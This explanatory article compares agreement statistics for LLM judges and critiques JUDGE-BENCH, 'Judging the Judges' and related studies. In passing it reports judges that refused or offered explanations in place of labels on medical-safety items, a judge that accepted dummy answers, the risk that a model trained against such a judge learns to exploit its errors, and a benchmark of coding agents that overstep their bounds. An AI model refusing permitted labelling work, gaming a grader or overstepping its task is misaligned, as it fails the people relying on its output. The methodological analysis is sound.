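# How well LLM judges agree with humans across tasks: JUDGE-BENCH, "Judging the Judges" and the G-Eval correlation claims

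## Three ways to measure whether a judge agrees with people

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, label or compare texts in place of a human rater. It may be given a quiz question, a reference answer and a chatbot's reply, and have to return "correct" or "incorrect". Or it may be given a summary and have to return a fluency score from 1 to 5. This is far cheaper than paying people, but a model can make mistakes and have biases that people do not share, so researchers check judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels on the same texts. Some early checks had good results, including the one for G-Eval, a method of scoring text with GPT-4. Two studies first posted in June 2024 tested whether such results generalise. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, noted that earlier work typically relied on a few datasets and models,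 and they compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets, which they call JUDGE-BENCH. Thakur, Ramayapally and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, used a single trivia task on which people rarely disagree, so that they could separate a judge's failings from ambiguity in the task.

Whether a judge "agrees" with people depends a good deal on the statistic. The two studies use the share of matching labels, that share corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi), and the correlation between two orderings.

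### Matching labels, and matching by luck

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same label, divided by the number of items. Write it $P_o$, for observed agreement. Now suppose that a chatbot answers 100 questions, that humans mark 80 of the answers correct, and that a lenient judge marks 95 correct:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
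| Humans: correct | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| Humans: incorrect | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge and people agree on 79 + 4 answers, so $P_o$ is 83%, but a program that printed "correct" every time would reach 80%. The judge caught only 4 of the 20 wrong answers, and it gives the chatbot a score of 95 where people give 80.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw percentages do not compare well across studies. Fewer categories mean more lucky matches: two people labelling at random will agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Luck also grows when one category is much more common than the others. The standard remedy is to estimate the agreement that chance alone would produce, $P_e$, and to work out how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

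$$\text{chance-corrected agreement} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa and pi share this formula and differ only in $P_e$. Let $p_k$ be the share of items to which the humans give label $k$, and $q_k$ the share to which the judge gives it. Kappa keeps the two raters' habits separate, while pi pools them:

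$$P_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_k\,q_k \qquad\qquad P_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \left(\frac{p_k + q_k}{2}\right)^2$$

For the lenient judge, kappa's chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.26. Pi pools the human and judge labels, which together are 87.5% "correct" and 12.5% "incorrect". Its chance agreement is therefore 0.875² + 0.125² = 0.781, and pi is about 0.22. The program that always prints "correct" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

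A second judge also agrees with the humans on 83 answers, so percent agreement can't distinguish it from the first, but its errors run both ways. It rejects 9 good answers and accepts 8 bad ones. Its kappa is about 0.48, and its overall score for the chatbot is 79, one point off the humans' score.

There is no settled threshold for how high agreement should be. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) describes the scale that computational linguists adopted from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who discounted values below 0.67 and allowed firm conclusions only at 0.8 or above. The lenient judge falls far short of this standard, though Krippendorff himself considered it no more than plausible.

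### Getting the order right

Many tasks call for a grade, not a label, and there researchers usually turn to Spearman correlation. It replaces each rater's scores with ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. Where there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$.

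Suppose humans score four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranks are identical, so every $d_i$ is zero and the correlation is 1. But the judge never gives the human score, so exact agreement is 0. Humans and the judge each use the labels 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so kappa's chance agreement is 3/16 and kappa is about −0.23.

Both numbers are correct. Spearman correlation measures whether the judge ranks texts in the same order as people do, and scoring every text one point higher doesn't change the order. Unweighted kappa counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and with the common quadratic weights it is 0.71 for the same four pairs of scores. James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that correlation indicates association and not reliability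 in the strict sense. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of LLM judges, makes the same point about linear correlation and therefore adds kappa as a second step after correlation.

Spearman correlation measures whether a judge ranks things in the same order as people do. This is enough for finding the best of several models, because a judge that marks every model down equally, which "Judging the Judges" compares to a very strict teacher, still ranks them correctly. The paper uses Spearman to compare rankings of nine exam-taker models (the models whose answers the judges grade) by total score. JUDGE-BENCH uses it for graded judgments of texts, and uses kappa for categorical labels. In the model rankings, errors on single answers can cancel out in the totals, and swapping two neighbouring models lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.98.

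Both studies also estimate a human ceiling, which is how well a single human rater agrees with the combined label of several raters, as a guide to the best a judge could do. These measures all use the human labels as the standard. Bavaresco and colleagues concede that a judge and its human raters may agree because they have similar biases, and no agreement statistic can detect that.

### When one label dominates

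The main objection to chance correction is that the result depends on how often each label occurs as well as how often the raters match. If two raters agree on 90% of items and both use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If both instead use one label 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44. In Di Eugenio and Glass's example, that share is 95%, and 90% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real set of ratings in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Nearly all the matches were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the matches between "yes" and "no", without changing the number of disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

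So is the low value an artefact? Artstein and Poesio argue that it is justified. When one label is very common, raters can match often without telling the categories apart at all, and the real test is whether they agree on the rare label. They show that if two raters use the labels equally often as each other, and δ is the share of items that both give the rare label and ε is half the share on which they disagree, then

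$$\kappa = \pi = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - (\delta + \varepsilon)}$$

In the case with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44, δ and ε are both 0.05. The first fraction is one half, which means that when one rater gives an item the rare label, the other rater does so only half the time. Subtracting the second fraction, about 0.06, gives the kappa of 0.44, which is a reasonable description of that performance.

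This matters for LLM judges because the rare label is often the one a test is meant to find. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports a kappa of 0.85 between the model Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations and reports that raw agreement was high. That explanation is reasonable, but a kappa near zero gives no evidence that the judge can catch these violations, and the sample may contain too few of them to tell.

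The objection does show that kappas from datasets with different label frequencies are not directly comparable. A gap between 0.80 and 0.44 may come from label frequencies alone, and an average over many datasets has the same problem. So do comparisons within one study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and uses kappa because most labels were expected to be negative. Its kappas for single criteria range from 0.34 to 1.00, and some of that spread may reflect how often each fault appeared.

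People also misread the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show the effect of one category dominating. But with the same raw agreement, two evenly used labels would give almost the same kappa, 0.60. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges and finds that exact match exceeds kappa by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, where raters pick the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie, and by 10.4 points on RewardBench, another set of paired answers. It attributes the difference to balanced labels raising chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. The best judge's figures on MT-Bench (0.849 exact match, kappa 0.511) imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, which is possible only if one verdict makes up at least 69% of the labels.

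Another way to correct for chance is to treat the labels as equally likely instead of estimating their frequencies. For two labels, this gives $2P_o - 1$, which Di Eugenio and Glass recommend reporting beside kappa and pi. It is a poor guide on its own, since the lenient judge would get 0.66 and the program that always prints "correct" would get 0.60.

### Kappa or pi

In the first version of their paper Thakur and colleagues reported kappa. In the later version they replaced it with pi, which they call the more robust measure, and they thank Mark Tygert for pointing out kappa's limitations to them. The limitation that pi removes is the one Di Eugenio and Glass call the bias problem. Because kappa multiplies the two raters' separate frequencies, its chance agreement falls as their habits drift apart, and for a given percent agreement kappa then goes up. In their example two raters agree on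 65 of 100 items. When one rater uses the first label 55 times and the other 60 times, kappa is 0.29 and pi 0.28. When one uses it 75 times and the other only 40 times, with the same 65 matches, pi stays at 0.28 and kappa climbs to 0.36. (For this second case the paper prints 0.27 and 0.418, which do not follow from its own table.)

When a judge grades answers with two labels, pi's chance agreement exceeds kappa's by half the square of the difference between the judge's overall score and the humans'. The lenient judge's score is 15 points too high, so the excess is 0.15² / 2, or about 0.011. That excess is the only reason its pi is 0.22 while its kappa is 0.26. If people will use the benchmark for its overall score, there is a case for pi, because it penalizes the judge for getting that score wrong.

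Artstein and Poesio prefer pi for testing whether an annotation procedure is reproducible, but they deny that kappa rewards raters for differing. In their view, pi estimates how often arbitrary raters would match by chance, while kappa estimates this for the two raters being compared. An LLM judge is one particular model with known habits, not an arbitrary rater, so a user may reasonably want to know how well it performs given those habits. Artstein and Poesio also argue that a match between raters with opposite leanings deserves more confidence than one between like-minded raters. The lenient judge's results support this in a small way, since it gives the label "incorrect" only five times and the humans agree in four of those cases.

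Pi also doesn't solve the problem of dominant labels. In the examples with 90% agreement, the two raters use each label as often as each other, so pi equals kappa and also falls from 0.80 to 0.44 when one label dominates. Not all of kappa's critics favour pi. Thakur and colleagues cite a paper by Chicco, Warrens and Jurman that, judging by its title, argues for the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. One appendix in the revised version of "Judging the Judges" mistakenly gives kappa's formula for Scott's pi, multiplying the raters' separate totals instead of pooling them.

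Pi seems better suited to testing whether a judge could stand in for any competent human rater, which is how most people use these studies. But the choice makes little difference. Pi can never exceed kappa, the gap between them shrinks as agreement rises, and it is only 0.04 even for a judge as lenient as the one above. JUDGE-BENCH uses kappa, and differences in label frequencies across its 20 datasets probably matter much more than the choice of coefficient.

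## Variation across 20 datasets: the JUDGE-BENCH study

Bavaresco and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets in which people had already rated texts. It has just over 70,000 items, and the tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a prompt is toxic or a piece of reasoning is sound, and how good a translation, summary, recipe or chatbot reply is. About three quarters of the items are translations, but the study's averages weight each dataset equally, so a set of 52 recipes counts as much as one with nearly 20,000 translations.

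The 11 judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and nine models with downloadable weights, including Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. For half of the datasets, the judges received the instructions given to the human raters. JUDGE-BENCH did not have the original instructions for the other half, which includes all the translation sets, so it used prompts based on each dataset's paper. On those datasets, the judges and the human raters may have been answering slightly different questions. Every prompt told the judge to choose one of the allowed labels without explaining its choice. If a reply contained no usable label, JUDGE-BENCH substituted one at random.

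GPT-4o had the best overall results, and they vary enormously:

| Dataset | What the judge decides | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Categories (kappa)* | | | |
| LLMBar-natural | which of two answers follows an instruction | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies | whether a logical argument is sound | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Medical-safety | how serious a question is, how risky an answer | 0.01 | – |
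| DICES-990 | whether a chatbot's reply is safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Average, all categorical sets | | 0.28 ± 0.32 | |
| *Graded scores (Spearman)* | | | |
| ROSCOE-GSM8K | quality of mathematical reasoning | 0.82 | – |
| WMT 2023 Zh-En | quality of Chinese–English translation | 0.17 | – |
| Average, all graded sets | | 0.50 ± 0.21 | |

Choosing a different model doesn't solve the problem. Llama-3.1-70B had the same average kappa as GPT-4o, and no model led on every property. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and all the models did badly at judging whether a reply is engaging.

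Changing the prompt gave no consistent gain either. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, raised Llama-3.1-70B's kappa from 0.46 to 0.92 on LLMBar-adversarial, a set of answers designed to fool LLM judges. But it cut GPT-4o's kappa on ROSCOE-GSM8K from 0.59 to 0.29. On Topical Chat it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.05 to 0.57, but that set has only 60 items. JUDGE-BENCH tested paraphrased prompts and few-shot prompts (which include worked examples) on only three difficult datasets and three open models. The examples helped the small Llama-3.1-8B with translations and did little for the other two models, but a test this limited is weak evidence against using them.

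### Refusals and the safety datasets

GPT-4o's four lowest kappas are on Medical-safety and the three versions of DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Without these four, GPT-4o's average kappa rises from 0.28 to 0.42, and the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to about 0.22. So it matters a lot whether these four results measure judgment.

On Medical-safety, GPT-4o gave a valid reply for only 35% of the items. The models often refused, or offered explanations and help where the prompt asked for a label. Most of GPT-4o's labels are therefore random draws, and its kappa of 0.01 is poor evidence about its medical judgment. But invalid replies can't fully explain the low kappa, because it would have been roughly a third, even with the random labels, if all the valid replies had matched the human labels. Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemini 1.5 also had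 kappas just below zero, though they gave valid replies for 96% or 97% of the items.

Medicine itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies. In the ten whose kappas it compares, the values run from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78, and in 13 studies that report correlations, the median is 0.69. Researchers usually write the prompt and scoring guide for these judges with one task in mind, an advantage the JUDGE-BENCH models lacked. The kappas also come from only ten of the 134 studies, and teams may be more likely to publish validations that went well. Some of the good results are fragile, too. In one study in the review, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

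On DICES, nearly all replies were valid, but the labels included "Unsure", and the models preferred "Unsure" or "Unsafe" to "Safe". Bavaresco and colleagues give this as the reason for the low scores, but it explains them only partly. If a judge avoided "Safe" regardless of the conversation, its labels would be unrelated to the human ones and kappa would be near zero. A kappa of −0.24 means the judge disagreed with people more often than chance would predict, which could happen, for example, if it said "Unsure" mostly about conversations people called unsafe. The paper doesn't explain this pattern. A longer prompt that spelled out what safety means lowered Llama-3.1-70B's kappa on the expert-rated version from −0.13 to −0.36.

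### How high is the human ceiling?

Human raters also disagree with each other, and an LLM judge can't match labels that are mostly noise. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, is only 0.08 for the human raters of Topical Chat, 0.09 for the WMT 2020 Chinese–English translations and 0.14 for DICES-990.

To allow for this, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human ceiling wherever they had several ratings per item. They simulated a single rater by picking one rater's answer at random for each item, then measured how well these answers agreed with the combined human labels. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. GPT-4o came close to the ceiling on QAGS and on NewsRoom, a set of news summaries, and beat it on recipes (0.78 against 0.65). On most other datasets the models fell well short.

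The combined label appears to include the vote of the rater being tested, which gives that rater an advantage over any outside judge. If three raters label items at random with two equally common labels, each will still match the majority 75% of the time, because a rater differs from the majority only when the other two both choose the opposite label. Kappa will then be 0.5. The reported ceiling for Topical Chat's categorical labels is only slightly higher, at 0.58.

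For graded scores, suppose that $k$ raters each report a shared opinion plus independent noise of equal size, and that any two raters' scores correlate at $r$. The correlation of a single rater with the average of all $k$, and the correlation of an outside judge who knows the shared opinion perfectly, are

$$\rho_{\text{single rater}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}} \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{perfect judge}} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

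With three raters and $r = 0.5$, the first formula gives 0.82. For the WMT 2020 English–German translations, where alpha is 0.5, the reported ceiling is 0.81. With $r = 0.09$, the formula gives 0.63, and the reported ceiling for Chinese–English is 0.62. These close matches suggest that the ceiling includes the rater's own vote.

The second formula gives 0.87 for English–German and 0.48 for Chinese–English. So the ceiling is too low where raters agree fairly well and too high where they barely agree. With three raters, the crossover is at $r = 0.25$. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o reached 0.54 on the Chinese–English set, above the estimated maximum of 0.48. This is probably because alpha drops when some raters score more harshly than others, even if they rank the texts alike.

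The same calculation helps interpret a more recent result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three people and three LLM judges score legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people, and each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgment. That may be right, but with human scores this noisy, even a perfect judge might reach a correlation of only about 0.5.

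Noisy labels may also explain some of the odder gaps between datasets in JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's correlation for English–German translation is 0.63 on the 2020 set and 0.22 on the 2023 set. The 2020 scores combine ratings from three professional translators, while JUDGE-BENCH had one score per translation for 2023, which may come from a single rater. The two sets also used different rating scales.

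Human disagreement doesn't explain all of the variation, though. On Inferential strategies, the raters agreed perfectly, but GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.42. An alpha of exactly 1 is unusual, and the paper's overview of the datasets lists no individual annotations for this one, so the raters may have settled on their labels together. LLMBar is a better test because in both of its versions one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, which leaves little room for differences of opinion. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58 in the version whose wrong answers were designed to mislead LLM judges, and Mixtral-8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20.

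### Experts, and text written by machines

On JUDGE-BENCH's graded tasks, all the models correlated better with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, though they call this speculative. The finding is easy to over-read because the two kinds of rater worked on different datasets. The non-experts judged news summaries and whether a reply fits a conversation, while the experts judged translations, reasoning and dialogue quality. Only one version of DICES has scores against both groups on the same conversations, and the difference there is small and inconsistent: GPT-4o's kappa is −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd, while Mixtral-8x22B's is −0.15 and −0.08. This comparison is weak evidence because of the problems with DICES, but it doesn't support the explanation.

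All the models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. The paper interprets this as a sign that LLMs are biased towards their own output. But the tasks again differ, since the human-written sets include conversations and linguists' example sentences, while the machine-written ones include summaries and recipes. A lower correlation also doesn't show favouritism, because adding a point to the score of every machine-written summary would leave the Spearman correlation unchanged. Showing a preference would require comparing the judge's scores for human and machine texts that people rate as equally good.

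Data leakage may also affect the results, because a model may have seen a dataset's labels in training. The paper marks four datasets as known to have leaked. GPT-4o scored above its average on three of them: the grammaticality set CoLA (0.34), its companion CoLA-grammar (0.47) and NewsRoom (0.59). It reached only 0.35 on the fourth, the summary set SummEval, though about 13% of its replies there were invalid and were replaced with random labels. Leakage may have inflated some results, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so the size of the effect can't be determined from these scores.

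### A different way to set the human baseline

What most users want to know is whether a judge is as good as another human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test that avoids the problem of raters voting for themselves. It needs at least three raters and perhaps 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one human rater, $j$, aside. For each item, check whether the LLM or rater $j$ agrees better with the remaining raters.
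2. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which rater $j$ does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. The LLM beats rater $j$ if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the LLM, and the authors set it at 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts.
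4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

The results can differ greatly from raw agreement. In WAX, where raters choose among 16 kinds of relation between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items. It still passed because the raters themselves agree only a third of the time. On MT-Bench it matched the majority on 68% of items but failed, despite the larger allowance.

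Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and whether a model passed again depended heavily on the dataset. With plain prompts, nearly all the models passed on two sets of restaurant reviews and one of climate articles, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Results also varied within datasets. In assessing pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on colour but struggled with shape. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved nearly all the judges, and two models then passed on SummEval. Chain-of-thought made results worse in 45% of cases.

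### Newer judges

The models in JUDGE-BENCH are now more than two years old, and no one seems to have re-run the full collection with models from 2025 or 2026. *Judge's Verdict* compares many more judges (54), but only on question answering. The closest thing to an update is *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which ran 18 models on 20 datasets, including 300-item samples from DICES-350 and SummEval.

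Their test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The LLM passes if the swap increases disagreement by significantly less than 10% (at the 5% level). With chain-of-thought prompts, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%) passed. Using each judge's best prompt raises the pass rate to 47%, but this is somewhat generous because it picks the best of several attempts after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

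Some of those passes mean little, because a judge that answers at random can pass when the human raters hardly agree. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, and several of their datasets fall below that.

A mixed panel has one human–human pair of labels and two human–LLM pairs, so if alpha is treated as the average of the three, we can estimate the agreement between the LLM and a typical human. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on SummEval, the estimate is about 0.68, compared with 0.60 between two humans. On DICES-350 it is about 0.11, compared with 0.20. That is positive, unlike the kappas in JUDGE-BENCH, but replacing a human with an LLM lowered agreement on DICES-350 for ten of the eleven models. On the Loneliness dataset, as on Inferential strategies, humans agreed with each other but the models didn't agree with them. Human alpha on Loneliness is 0.90,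 but no judge passed and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report more encouraging results. People rated the sentiment and toxicity of several hundred sentences from 1 to 7. The researchers tried 120 judge designs on each task, combining ten recent reasoning models with different prompts and rating scales. On average, a design's mean score was only 0.11 points from the human mean, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that figure. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment, and it exceeded half a point in 83% of the toxicity designs. These errors are still small, but the task was fairly easy. An AI model wrote the sentences with instructions to vary how toxic or positive they were, and each human score averaged the ratings of 10 or 15 people.

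The third task was to mark answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. The 60 designs averaged 96.5% accuracy. But for 553 of the 600 items, the "true" label was the verdict that at least 90% of the designs had given, so average accuracy on those items could not have been below 90%.

This study shows better than JUDGE-BENCH could how much the design matters when the task stays fixed. The choice of model made the most difference overall, and no model was consistently the best. Across 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, mostly because the judges gave higher ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. On the exam questions, longer prompts barely changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers they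 had accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

### From "not yet ready" to "validate first"

The JUDGE-BENCH paper's conclusion changed between versions. In the earlier abstract, Bavaresco and colleagues wrote that LLMs are "not yet ready to systematically replace human judges in NLP" (natural language processing). In the version published in July 2025, they call models reliable on some tasks and advise researchers to check a model's verdicts against human labels before relying on it as a judge.

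The later wording fits the evidence better. A verdict on LLMs in general goes out of date with each new model, and it poorly summarizes results that range from −0.24 to 0.84 for a single judge. The advice to validate on each task still holds for the models of 2026, which pass on some datasets and fail on others. Yet fewer than 8% of text-generation papers using an LLM judge explicitly checked it against people, according to a 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff.

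## High percent agreement can hide a poor judge

Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid the human disagreement that makes many JUDGE-BENCH results hard to interpret, so they used 400 questions with clear answers from TriviaQA, a collection drawn from quiz websites. Nine exam-taker models answered them: six versions of Llama-2, two of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge was given the question, the accepted answers and the model's reply, and had to return "correct" or "incorrect". Eleven judges were LLMs, from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo. The other two were string-matching programs. "Exact match" marks a reply correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer, and "contains" marks it correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere inside it.

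Three people graded 1,200 answers and on average agreed with the majority on 98.5% of them, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. The best judges, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached a pi of 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.87. "Judging the Judges" treats this as well short of human agreement, but each rater's own vote counted toward the majority, while the judges had to match a single person's labels. With three raters and two labels, two raters disagree with each other, on average, exactly twice as often as one rater disagrees with the majority. Two of these people would therefore agree on about 97% of answers, with a pi of about 0.92. On that basis, the best judges trail people by 0.04, half the gap the paper reports.

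### Scores that are far off

Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Humans marked about 70% of all the answers correct, so a program that always printed "correct" would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Llama-3 8B scored all nine exam-taker models too high, by 13 points on average. It gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B a score of 82.75, while humans gave it 56.5.

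Percent agreement limits how large this error can be. The gap between the judge's score and the human score is the share of answers the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects, so the gap can't exceed the share on which the judge and the humans disagree. The paper's remark that judges with over 90% agreement may be more than 10 points off can therefore be true only if the 90% is an average over several exam-takers. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans on at most 73.75% of the answers from Llama-2 13B chat, which can't be seen from its average agreement.

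According to the paper's abstract, the best judges' scores may differ from human scores by up to 5 points, but the gap is larger for the same exam-taker, Llama-2 13B chat. In the full table of scores, Llama-3 70B scores it 7.5 points higher than humans do, and Llama-3.1 70B scores it 8.25 points higher. On the other eight exam-takers, the three best judges are all within 4.25 points of the human scores. The paper doesn't explain the exception, but this model scored only 0.25 out of 100 on exact match, so it almost never replied with the bare answer. Oddly formatted replies may have led the judges to misgrade it, and their scores for it range from 41 to 82.75.

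The misprinted formula for pi matters much less. If the code used it, the value for Llama-3 8B would be too high by only about 0.01.

### Ranking models without scoring them correctly

A judge can get the scores wrong and still rank the models correctly. The table below gives Thakur and colleagues' pi and Spearman figures for five judges. The average errors and the last column are calculated from their table of scores.

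| Judge | Scott's pi | Average error in score | Spearman, as reported | Spearman, all nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | +2.7 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −1.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +10.1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| "Contains" | 0.64 | −14.8 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | +13.3 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

"Contains" scores every model 10 to 22 points too low because it rejects correct answers whose wording isn't on the list. Yet its only ranking mistake is swapping two neighbouring models, so this free program did as well as GPT-4 Turbo at showing which models are better.

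"Judging the Judges" makes the same claim for Mistral 7B, but that result depends on which models are included. The reported correlations are averages over five random draws of six models each. Over all nine models, Mistral 7B has a lower correlation than Llama-3 70B.

These differences are small, and the ranking task was fairly easy because most of the models are far apart, with human scores ranging from 56 to 91.5. Most of the mistakes are among nearly tied models, such as the three with human scores between 71.75 and 72.75. With 400 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the human order of those three is uncertain. The experiment gives little evidence that a cheap judge could choose between two versions of the same model, a common reason for running such tests.

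### What the judges let through

To measure leniency, "Judging the Judges" assumes that a judge grades an answer properly with probability $P_c$, and otherwise ignores the answer and marks it correct with probability $P_+$. The paper treats a $P_+$ above 0.5 as a sign of leniency. Its estimates of $P_+$ are between 0.69 and 0.99 for every LLM judge except JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading.

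But whether leniency raises a model's score depends on how good the model is. If a share $s$ of its answers is right, then under these assumptions

$$\text{judge's score} - s = (1 - P_c)(P_+ - s)$$

A judge overrates a model only if $P_+$ is greater than $s$. GPT-4 Turbo's $P_+$ is 0.69, and humans accepted 70% of answers overall, so its leniency should barely affect the average score it gives. That average is slightly lower than the humans' average. A judge like this will tend to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones.

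The formula also shows that some of the published estimates are wrong or are averages that hide wide variation. It predicts the average error to within about a point for the six judges with the highest pi. JudgeLM's reported $P_+$ of 0.19 implies that it should score models about 16 points too low, but it gave eight of the nine models higher scores than the humans did. For Llama-3 8B, the formula predicts an error of less than 2 points, but the actual error is 13.

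In an analysis of 900 answers from a small Llama model, the better judges failed to reject most under-specified answers, such as "December" where the answer is "December 20". GPT-4 Turbo rejected 34% of these and Llama-3 70B only 23%. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it 98% of the time and Llama-3 70B 97%.

The prompt may partly explain this. The human graders had a written rule that under-specified answers are incorrect, but the judges' standard prompt, as printed in the paper, omits it. Longer prompts that included the rule slightly raised overall agreement for the three best judges and lowered it for the others. The paper doesn't report whether these prompts helped the judges grade under-specified answers.

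The researchers also submitted dummy answers. Some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a significant number of questions. Some also rejected replies copied word for word from the list of accepted answers. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade one of the accepted answers instead, though they did not test this. Llama-2 70B's Scott's pi on real answers was 0.69, higher than Mistral 7B's, and did not reveal the problem. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to exploit these errors.

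### Youden's J and the case for balanced accuracy

$P_c$ is an old statistic under a new name. In the leniency model, a judge accepts a right answer with probability $P_c + (1 - P_c)P_+$, which is its true positive rate (TPR). It accepts a wrong answer with probability $(1 - P_c)P_+$, its false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$P_c = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

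where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. This is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the answers. The lenient judge from the first section, which agreed with people on 83% of answers, has a J of only 0.19.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that people should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and TNR and always ranks judges in the same order as J. Suppose that a model shows some behaviour, such as giving a right answer or breaking a safety rule, at a true rate $x$. The judge will measure

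$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

and if two models differ by $\Delta x$, the judge will measure a difference of $J \cdot \Delta x$. So a judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size but keeps the models in order. This explains how a judge can rank well and score badly. In the trivia experiment, 35.5 points separate the best and worst models on the human scores, but only 24 on Llama-3 8B's scores, close to the 22 that its $P_c$ of 0.63 would predict.

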